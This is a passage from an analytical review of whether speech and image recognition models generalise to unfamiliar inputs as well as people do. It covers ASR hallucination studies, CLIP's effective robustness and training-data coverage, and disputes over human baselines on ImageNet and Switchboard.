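Speech recognition models hallucinate more often as recordings become less familiar. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on recordings from courtrooms, medical consultations, meetings, homes and air traffic control. They used GPT-4o mini to detect hallucinations by comparing each transcript with the correct one. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 0.3% of recordings from clean audiobooks, 4.5% from medical consultations, 15.4% from US Supreme Court hearings and 15.8% from homes. Larger versions of Whisper hallucinated less than the smallest ones, but versions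 above the medium size improved only slightly.

The researchers measured the shift by averaging a network's internal representations of each collection and calculating how far that average was from the audiobooks' average. The correlation between this distance and the increase in hallucinations was 0.91.

This relationship is strong, but it is based on distance from audiobooks rather than from Whisper's training data. Whisper learned from varied web audio, so a courtroom recording could be very different from an audiobook and still resemble something Whisper was trained on. Speech may also be harder to hear in courtrooms and homes.

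Another weak point is the automatic judge, which agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. It also seems to label more than fluent inventions as hallucinations. On recordings altered to fool recognisers, it labelled 100% of the transcripts from HuBERT as hallucinations, although HuBERT assigns letters to slices of sound and has no decoder to make up sentences. Some of what Atwany and colleagues call hallucination must therefore be gibberish, so their rates are best read as the share of transcripts that bear little relation to the recording.

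### Stronger language models and unfamiliar speakers

Many recent recognisers pass the audio to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. That text is mostly standard English, so these systems might favour speakers of standard English and invent more words that nobody said. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, using nine models and about 43,000 English recordings. One model had no language model, three were versions of Whisper, and five used a large language model as the decoder.

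The table shows WER in percent for five of the nine. The first two columns are for recordings of Americans who all read the same set of sentences, and the last two are for recordings of volunteers around the world.

| Model | Language model in the decoder | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | None | 26.3 | 41.6 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
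| Whisper large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Large language model | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Large language model | 4.9 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | Large language model | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders don't widen racial gaps. They measure the gap by dividing the error rate for the worst-served group by the rate for the best-served group. This ratio was between 2.3 and 3.7 for the five newer models and between 3.1 and 4.0 for Whisper.

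The conclusion depends on that measure. Whisper large-v3 did best on Asian speakers, with an error rate of 3.3%, which makes its ratio high even though its error rates for Black and white speakers differ by less than a percentage point. Qwen3-ASR's error rates for those two groups differ by almost six points, but it is more accurate than Whisper for both, so a Black user would be better off with Qwen3-ASR despite its larger gap.

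On Indian accents, the newer models clearly did better. Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate than the much smaller Whisper-small, 19.0% against 17.6%, because it inserted so many extra words. These made up half of its errors on Indian speakers, and 43% of them came from loops, such as one that repeated "the 1st day of". The newer models inserted less than a third as many. Since one loop can produce dozens of extra words, a few of the 511 Indian recordings may have caused much of Whisper's problem.

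The difference became very large when the researchers silenced 30% of each recording in scattered chunks. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B inserted 1,353. Adding silence could also raise error rates much more for some speakers than for others. When the researchers added a stretch of silence that made recordings a quarter longer, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

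A stronger language model therefore doesn't necessarily invent more words. Ginjala and colleagues think that how a system processes the audio matters more than the size of its language model. Granite-Speech compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model, and about half of its insertions under the same conditions were repetitions. Qwen3-ASR compresses the audio least and had almost none. But each level of compression was tested only in one developer's models, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training data.

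Some of these results weaken the case that people do better. On the American recordings, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER rose from 4.7% to only 7.4% with noise as loud as the speech, and to only 5.0% with strong echo. Echo had been one of Whisper's clearest weaknesses compared with people, so that gap may have narrowed, although this study did not test people on the same recordings.

### Rearranged and overlapping speech

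People can understand speech that has been altered in ways that never occur in nature. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel repeated classic experiments with such speech on four networks, including wav2vec 2.0. One experiment cuts a recording into short pieces and plays each piece backwards. People understand it perfectly when the pieces last up to about 50 milliseconds, and the networks' accuracy varied with the length of the pieces in a similar way. Speeding up or slowing down the speech also had similar effects on people and networks. None of the networks had trained on such sounds, so these results are out-of-distribution (OOD) successes.

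One experiment gave a different result. Adding silences to very fast speech helped people understand it, but all four networks got worse with every increase in silence. When a program speeds up speech to nearly three times its normal rate, people lose much of it. If the program then cuts the fast speech into pieces and puts silences between them, people understand far more, and they do best when the silences bring the recording back to about its original length. The pieces are just as fast as before, so the silences seem to give listeners time to process them.

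Adolfi and colleagues argue that training on more or different data would not fix these failures. They think the networks lack some mechanism that people have, perhaps one linked to rhythms in brain activity that divide speech into syllable-sized portions. The pattern is striking because four quite different designs all failed in the same way. But all four networks learned to transcribe from audiobooks and got about 20% of words wrong even on unaltered speech. The human curves also come from earlier studies that used other recordings, so the comparison covers only the shape of the curves, not exact scores.

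Newer systems might behave differently. In experiments by Ginjala and colleagues, added silence did little harm to Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, although the silence was a single block in speech of normal speed. There is still some evidence that recognisers use timing differently from people. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tests words that are easy to confuse, such as "pill" and "peel". Changes to sentence timing that helped people listening in a second language barely helped Whisper. Slowing the whole sentence helped Whisper most, reducing its errors on the key words from 21.4% to 16.4%.

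Overlapping voices are a more common problem. Shah and colleagues' Speech Robust Bench tests recognisers on recordings of dinner parties and meetings, as well as on 114 artificial alterations of clean speech. Whisper large-v2 was the most robust English model on average, while Canary, which then led a popular public ranking of recognisers, came fifth. On a scale where higher is worse, Whisper scored 3.1 for added background noise, but 40.9 for dinner parties and meetings recorded with distant microphones and 34.9 for those recorded with close ones.

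Each score is the increase in word error rate (WER) divided by an estimate of how difficult the condition is. The estimate comes from software that predicts how people would rate the sound quality, not from people's transcripts. A recording can sound unpleasant and still be easy to follow, so the scores can be used to compare recognisers with each other but not with human listeners.

In *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) gave people and models an "auditory Turing test" made up of overlapping voices, distorted speech and other audio puzzles. Nine volunteers solved 52% of the puzzles on average, with individual scores from 30% to 83%. The best model, a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio, solved 9 of 131, or 6.9%.

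The gap is large, but the study is too weak to support much. The researchers chose these kinds of puzzle because they expected machines to fail them, and some resemble the audio tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. The paper names only the three smallest versions of Whisper. It also calls human performance "near-perfect", which doesn't fit a score of 52%. It gives a completion time for only 23 puzzles, so the volunteers may not have heard all 131.

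The advertised 917 challenges are 131 puzzles, each given to seven models. Two models got nothing right, and the paper lists 262 "tests with errors", exactly the number given to two models. The models gave far more than 262 wrong answers in total, so these errors may mean that the two models failed to run.

### When people and machines hear the same recordings

Direct comparisons are more mixed. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested people and recognisers on the kind of digital radio speech that emergency services use, with bursts of transmission errors. People had the best results overall and did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition, but Whisper beat them on short bursts with one speech-encoding method. People lost less accuracy than the machines as the bursts got longer, which is some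 of the best evidence that people still understand unfamiliar speech better.

In ordinary background noise, however, recent recognisers outperformed the 20 listeners in the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, even though the listeners could pause and replay each recording. The listeners could also mark words as incomprehensible instead of guessing. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares a recogniser's transcript and a second human transcript of American religious radio with the same first human transcript. The recogniser's transcript differed from the first only modestly more than the second human's did. Its WER was between 5% and 5.4%, even on AM stations.

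For the most unfamiliar voice in any of these studies, people did better than the recogniser only after long experience with the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser adapted to one Czech speaker with a severe speech impairment and a tube in the windpipe. Strangers who listened to short recordings had a character error rate of 118%, so they wrote down a great deal that the speaker had not said. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best of them, who was used to understanding the speaker by sound alone and knew what to expect, had an error rate of 42% and did significantly better than the recogniser.

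## The case that the tests no longer measure generalisation

A test measures generalisation beyond the training data only if its inputs differ from those data in some way that matters for the task. Researchers comparing people with machines on unusual pictures could safely assume that the pictures were unusual for the machine when most models learned from ImageNet's million or so photographs. That assumption is often false for models trained on web-scale data, which include blurred and noisy photographs, sketches and paintings. A high score on such pictures may therefore show only that the training data covered them.

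A model could have seen millions of sketches in training without needing them to recognise new ones. The best way to find out whether it needed them is to remove the sketches from the training data and train the model again. Researchers have done this for image models, but outside researchers can't do it for the leading speech recognisers.

### What web-scale data already contain

Li and colleagues found that the LAION-400M web collection contains pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Their search doesn't show how common such pictures are, and a collection of 400 million images will contain almost any kind of picture.

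Better figures exist for artwork. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They counted a picture as natural if it kept the fine texture of the real object, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. In a version of LAION without duplicates, at least 7.9% of the 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions. With a less strict classifier setting, the share was 13.9%. With the strict setting, they found only about 5,000 renditions in ImageNet's training set.

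Two widely used tests rely on drawings and other renditions being unfamiliar to the model. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-R shows 200 of the categories as art, patterns and other renditions. Both were hard for models trained on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings. LAION contains about 3,000 times as many drawings as ImageNet.

Some of the test pictures are on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

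### The line that most models follow

A web-trained model might do well on sketches simply because it is good at everything. Effective robustness separates the two by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted data with what its standard score predicts. To get the prediction, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, which had learned from ImageNet alone without any special technique for robustness, and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test. The points fell close to a straight line once both accuracies were on a logit scale:

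logit(p) = log[ p / (1 − p) ].

This scale stretches the ends of the range. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and on the logit scale it is nearly four times as big a step as going from 50% to 55%. The fitted line is

logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x),

where x is a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy and β(x) is the accuracy it should have on the shifted test. Effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which a model beats β(x).

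Noisy Student, the network trained on 300 million images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A model on the line with that score would get 79.7% on ImageNetV2, the newly collected copy of the ImageNet test. Noisy Student got 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

That is a small gain for 300 times as much data, and few of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested did much better. Training that helped models with artificial corruptions mostly didn't help with new photographs. Across models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above the line on ImageNetV2, while one trained on the same 300 million images as Noisy Student was 0.2 points below it.

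The gains were far larger on ImageNet-R, where extra data raised one model 29 points above the line. In 2020, when the first large gains appeared, Taori and colleagues warned that the extra data might contain renditions, and they asked the creators of the Instagram collection for more information.

Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to see how general the pattern was (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, accuracy on the original test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images, where the new test used images from later years. Larger training sets from the same source, longer training and different network designs changed accuracy on both tests but not the linear relationship between them.

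The line also has exceptions. With one common type of random noise added to the CIFAR-10 pictures, it explained only 44% of the variation. It disappeared on microscope images of breast cancer tissue, where models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on shifted data.

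Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why the line exists, and it also shows how a model could leave it. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs for each are scattered around a centre yμ with noise of size σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy

acc = Φ( θ·μ / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift changes the centre to y(αμ + κΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the noise to γσ. The accuracy becomes

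acc′ = Φ( (α θ·μ + κ θ·Δ) / (γσ) ).

When d is large, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so θ·Δ is close to zero and Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc). This is a straight line on a scale very similar to the logit, and it is the same for every classifier that learned θ without information about Δ. If the training data include examples of the shift, θ can point partly towards Δ, and the classifier can end up above the line. Real images are far more complicated than this model, but it shows how having already seen the shift could explain a system's position above the line.

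### How CLIP left the line

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP scored clearly above the line on natural shifts. CLIP learned to match images with text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category, without training on ImageNet's labels. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reports that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

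CLIP models had a much smaller advantage, or none, on tests that did not use natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that they generally did no better than comparable standard models on such tests in its benchmark.

CLIP is above the line partly because it wasn't trained on ImageNet's own photographs, as standard models are, so its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test is lower than it could be. When OpenAI's researchers used those photographs to train a simple classifier on CLIP's features, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell only slightly, yet most of its effective robustness disappeared. A model can therefore be above the line because it is unusually good on the shifted test or because it never specialised in the standard one.

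CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness wasn't obvious. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording of the category descriptions, and the training formula that rewards matching images with their captions.

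To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo site Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both models stayed close to the usual line on most shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models.

The opposite experiment used about 15 million Flickr pictures, a collection on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the pictures without the text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

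More than a hundred variations in the category descriptions made no real difference to effective robustness, and neither did the training formula when the pictures came from ImageNet. Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images, because training on a random fraction of a collection lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kind of images. The models in these experiments were weak by OpenAI's standards, but several lines of evidence agree. They don't show which property of the web images matters. The images might be varied enough to teach CLIP something general, or they might simply include the styles used in the tests.

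### Removing near-copies and removing a whole style

OpenAI checked 35 test collections for pictures that were also in CLIP's training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the overlapping pictures from the tests rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But this check can find only copies, so a test sketch of a violin would pass even if the training data contained thousands of other violin sketches.

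In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes for them, which reflect both content and style. Accuracy rose with similarity. CLIP recognised about 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. But pictures of common objects in typical poses probably have more close matches and are also easier to recognise, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the matches helped.

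They therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture z in ImageNet's training set, and deleted every LAION picture x for which

s(t, x) > s(t, z).

Deleting the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.3 million of roughly 200 million images, left the test no closer to the remaining web data than to ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% before the deletion. It scored 68.3% on ImageNet. Based on the trend among ImageNet-trained models, a model with that ImageNet score would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches, about 30 points below CLIP's result.

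This may be a less serious problem than it looks for the view that the scores reflect coverage because, as the researchers pointed out, sketches of other animals and objects had stayed in the training data. They explained that removing all sketches would have required a classifier that could recognise every sketch, and a decision on cases such as tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

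A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier. They tuned it so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, and used it to select a training set of 57 million natural images. They trained CLIP on this set and on others of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images (57 million each) | Natural test images | Test renditions |
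|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images without renditions was only about 40% as accurate as the ordinary model. This ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The model trained on natural images had the highest score on natural test images, so it wasn't worse in general.

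The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they removed different things. For a test sketch of a dog, the first experiment deleted the most similar training images, which would mostly have been other sketches of dogs. The second deleted all sketches, along with many borderline images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifier on the first experiment's training set and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. A model trained on that set could learn what a line drawing is from sketches of cats and chairs, learn what a dog is from photographs, and combine the two.

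How much of this counts as generalisation depends on what "unlike the training data" means. Recognising a sketched dog after seeing sketches only of other things is a real achievement, and the first experiment is evidence that CLIP can do something close to it. The second shows that CLIP does much worse when the style is new. Most of CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch comes from recognising objects in a style it has already seen, so the score is weak evidence that web-trained models can handle unfamiliar styles, which is what some people cite it to show.

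The result for sketches and paintings doesn't hold for every natural shift. In the 2023 experiment, LAION's pictures were not noticeably closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet's were. Deleting the 266,000 LAION pictures that were closer reduced accuracy on ObjectNet by only 0.3 points. The CLIP model trained on natural images alone also kept its full effective robustness on ObjectNet and the other natural test sets. The styles covered in training therefore can't explain CLIP's success with household objects in odd positions, though the natural images might include more odd positions than ImageNet does.

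The scale of the experiments also leaves some doubt. The models reached about 40% accuracy with 57 million training images, and the systems people use today learned from far more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that the loss would persist at larger scales because it was so stable across the range they tested. That is reasonable, but a model trained on several billion photographs and no drawings might still show a smaller loss.

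### Why nobody can run the same check on speech

The nearest equivalent of CLIP in speech recognition is Whisper. On other collections of speech, it made about half as many errors as a LibriSpeech-trained model with the same LibriSpeech score, so it too is well above the line. Its success could also come from coverage. Whisper's error rate in each language depends heavily on how much audio of that language it trained on, which is some sign of this. But OpenAI has not released the audio, so outsiders can't search it for test recordings or retrain the model without all the telephone calls, for instance.

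*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, a 2025 paper, examined whether the words in LibriSpeech overlap with the text used to train language models. LibriSpeech consists of readings of books from Project Gutenberg, and developers of language models train on the same books. Of the 11,126 recordings in LibriSpeech's development and test sets, 6,873 come from books that are also in the Pile, a large public text collection. Some newer recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript. If that model was trained on the book, it can guess words that the audio leaves unclear. A good LibriSpeech score may then partly reflect memory of the text, even if the system was never trained on the recording.

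*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found more direct overlap between training and test data. The developer of one 2024 model reported both training and evaluating it on a list of collections that included the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set. Another team reported a word error rate (WER) of 17.1% after training on 300 hours of Swiss radio and testing on a separate part of the same broadcasts, with the same speakers, studios and transcription habits. A third team reported 12.1%, but about half of its training audio came from the group that had made the test. The paper reports 25.6% for its own version of Whisper, which it calls an honest baseline. The figures don't all come from the same test, so comparing them can't show how much the overlap affected the error rates.

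Swiss German is a small field whose developers describe their data openly enough for others to notice such problems. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) notes that speech researchers check for overlap between training and test data mainly by comparing text. Its researchers did not compare the audio in their test questions with their training audio, and they say that speech research lacks tests designed from the start to be free of overlap.

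Another approach is to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given recording. *AudioTrace* (November 2026) does this for models that answer questions about audio, by asking them about the recording. The method worked much better when the researchers supplied the exact questions and answers from training, which an outsider wouldn't have. Evidence of training was still detectable after moderate changes to the audio, but strong noise largely removed it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies model scale and shifts in the data as reasons methods for detecting overlap fail.

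Even a perfect detector of this kind would find only copies. It could show that a speech recogniser wasn't trained on a particular recording of a child in a noisy kitchen, but not whether it was trained on 10,000 others like it. Recordings made after a system's release guarantee that it hasn't memorised the test, but they have the same limitation. The CLIP experiments suggest that memorised copies were the smaller part of the problem.

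### Whether wide coverage is good enough

Someone who needs a speech recogniser for call-centre audio may not care if it works only because it was trained on a great deal of such audio. Training on a wide range of conditions is a legitimate way to make a system reliable, and it is probably the best way available for conditions that developers can foresee.

Replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images in CLIP's training set with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The model trained on the random LAION sample did nearly as well with perhaps 5 to 8 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Models therefore seem to learn something from large training sets that makes a new style easier to pick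 up, which memorising pictures alone would not do.

Broad training data doesn't ensure that a system can handle inputs nobody thought to include. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP was good at reading computer-generated text, which was common in its training data, but identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection correctly. A simple statistical method applied directly to the pixels did better, though the comparison isn't quite fair because that method was trained on MNIST. Handwritten digits are an ordinary kind of image, but when the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures like them. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying weakness of deep learning and instead relies on everything being in the training data, which they called "a naive assumption".

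CLIP is now more than five years old, and a developer could fix this failure by adding handwritten digits to the training data. But that would only add coverage, and wouldn't show where the next gap is. Outsiders can't easily predict this if the developer keeps the training data secret.

Doubts about the older tests make machines' good scores on noise and sketches weaker evidence of generalisation, but they don't show that people are ahead. The best models also matched or beat the best people on LAION-C, a test designed to avoid this overlap. The doubts matter more to someone who has to decide whether to trust a system somewhere new. In the cancer-tissue experiment, models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals ranged from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at a new one, and only testing them on images from that hospital could show which were accurate there.

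## How human performance is measured and whether the comparison is fair

Whether a machine matches human performance depends as much on the human score as on the machine's. The human score varies with the experiment's volunteers, time limits, screens and rules, and changing these can move it by more than the gap between people and machines. The two best-known human error rates in the field, for ImageNet photographs and Switchboard telephone calls, were both sensitive to test conditions in this way.

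### The 5% human error rate on ImageNet

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is 5.1%, and it comes from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, this person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, choosing five of the 1,000 categories for each. The screen listed every category, with 13 example photographs of each. Labelling an image took about a minute on average, but some dogs, birds and monkeys took several. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images.

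Another person practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. Nearly half of those errors happened because the person didn't notice that the right category was on the list. On the 204 images that both people labelled, the one with more practice made 11 errors and the other made 24. The extra practice probably explains the difference, although two people are too few to rule out a difference in talent.

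The human benchmark could therefore have been 12%, which GoogLeNet had already beaten easily, or 2.4%, the error rate on the images both people labelled if either person's answer counts. The 2.4% figure is too generous to people, because the pair had up to ten guesses per image and the network had five.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The human figure was measured on 1,500 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the network's lead of 0.16 points meant very little. The paper warns that the result doesn't show that machines are better at recognising objects in general. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of a trained human.

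Most of that person's errors had little to do with eyesight. About 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. None came from an object being small or thin, compared with about 21% of GoogLeNet's errors. The 5% error rate mostly measures how well someone had learned an unusual list of category names. A network trained on ImageNet learns from about 1,200 photographs of each category, and it scores every category for every image.

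The comparison depends on how answers are scored, too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored the best of the five people Shankar's team had trained, counting any label that fits the picture as correct. This person's error rate was 2.6% overall, 1.0% on objects and 4.6% on living things. By 2022 the best models had a lower error rate overall, but still a slightly higher one on objects.

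### The Switchboard dispute

For years researchers cited the 4% human word error rate (WER) on Switchboard given in Lippmann's comparison. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this figure rested on a personal communication. Their employer, Microsoft, sent recordings every week to a transcription company, where one worker wrote each transcript and another corrected it. One week the researchers included the standard test recordings without saying so, to measure how accurately professionals transcribed in their normal work. Microsoft's recogniser made slightly fewer errors than the professionals, and Microsoft announced human parity.

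Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM thought the human error rates looked high, so they measured them again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They used three transcribers with a record of good work, and a senior colleague checked the transcripts. The transcribers studied the official guidelines, listened to the recordings three or four times, and took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio. The table gives WER in percent. Switchboard consists of calls between strangers, and CallHome consists of calls between friends and relatives.

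| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM's recogniser was more accurate than Microsoft's, and it also beat Microsoft's professional transcribers on both sets of calls. Saon and colleagues still concluded that machines had not reached parity, because IBM's own transcribers had set a higher standard. On Switchboard, whether the system matched humans depends on which of IBM's transcribers it is compared with. On CallHome, even the least accurate of them did better than both companies' systems before the transcripts were checked.

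Both teams' measurements are reasonable. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on similar calls, in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. Microsoft's figure is useful for judging whether a machine could replace a routine transcription service, while IBM's is closer to how much of a phone call people can make out if they try hard.

CallHome is a better test of generalisation than Switchboard, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data. The training calls were also almost all between strangers, so the casual talk on CallHome was a real shift for the machines. In IBM's experiment, going from Switchboard to CallHome raised the recogniser's error rate by 4.8 points and the best transcriber's by only 1.7. In Microsoft's, the error rate rose by 5.4 points for the professional transcribers and by slightly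 less for the recogniser. IBM's experiment therefore suggests that people handle the shift much better than machines, but Microsoft's suggests that they don't. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference between the two human scores on CallHome to IBM's best transcriber omitting far fewer words, which looks more like a difference in care than in hearing.

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that a conversation has no script, so the official transcript used for scoring is also written by human transcribers, who lack the background that the speakers share. Some of the remaining 5% may therefore be mistakes in the official transcript.

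Microsoft's announcement received wide publicity. Ian Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, notes that the company's speech group openly said in presentations that parity on one benchmark does not mean parity everywhere.

### How long people look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see a photograph to recognise the object in it. They showed online workers 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A pattern then covered the picture, and the worker chose from the names of 50 household objects. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most of the seven chose the right name.

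Nearly 90% of a model's score on these two collections comes from pictures that people find easy. Showing pictures only briefly lowers people's accuracy slightly on easy ones but steeply on harder ones. In a laboratory test, 12 people given ten seconds were almost perfect even on the hardest pictures, where most models lost a lot of accuracy. The common 200-millisecond limit therefore understates human ability mainly on hard pictures, where people would have the largest lead. In the study of unusual poses, people also lost their advantage when they had only 40 milliseconds.

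People also did about equally well on ObjectNet and ImageNet, while models did worse on ObjectNet. The original ObjectNet study lacked this human comparison, but the comparison covers only 50 categories and uses pictures that the researchers had cropped around the object.

Online testing also distorted measures of human accuracy, overstating it when images were shown very briefly and understating it when they were shown for longer. At 17 milliseconds, laboratory participants were only about half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home monitors leave a picture on the screen for up to twice as long as intended. At ten seconds, the laboratory group was about 10 percentage points more accurate, which Mayo and colleagues attribute to fewer distractions.

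In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people on questions about pictures, such as where one object is in relation to another. The 960 questions came from ten existing tests, and most had two possible answers. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. It rose to 75.8% when they could look as long as they liked, and to 81.0% when they also read the question beforehand. On one of the ten tests, accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst conditions.

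Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, and six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. For seven models, then, whether they beat people depended on the conditions those people were given. The conditions made no difference to the outcome for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model that scored 93.5%.

### Answer options, practice, pay and expertise

Kang and colleagues also gave people 192 of the questions with their original two to five answer options instead of two. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Most of the human drop occurred because guesses were less likely to be right. Among people who read the question first and had unlimited time, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, but the accuracy expected from guessing also fell, from 50% to about 25%. Rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives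 100, as in the MOCHI test, the two scores are 47 and 44. The number of options therefore does little harm to the comparison if people and models get the same options, but comparing a human score from two options with a model score from four would be badly misleading.

Practice and expertise are hard to separate in people, as the two ImageNet labellers show. How much they help depends on the material. People can recognise a chair without training, but someone who knows dog breeds would have avoided many of the mistakes behind the 5.1% human error rate.

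The effect of payment on human scores is unknown because neither Mayo and colleagues nor the Delft team varied pay on its own. Mayo and colleagues paid online workers over $10 an hour and laboratory participants $20 for a session of just under an hour. The laboratory group was more accurate when it had time to look, but it also had an experimenter in the room and a better monitor. The volunteers in the Delft listening tests were unpaid acquaintances or fellow students.

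### Listeners who know the speakers

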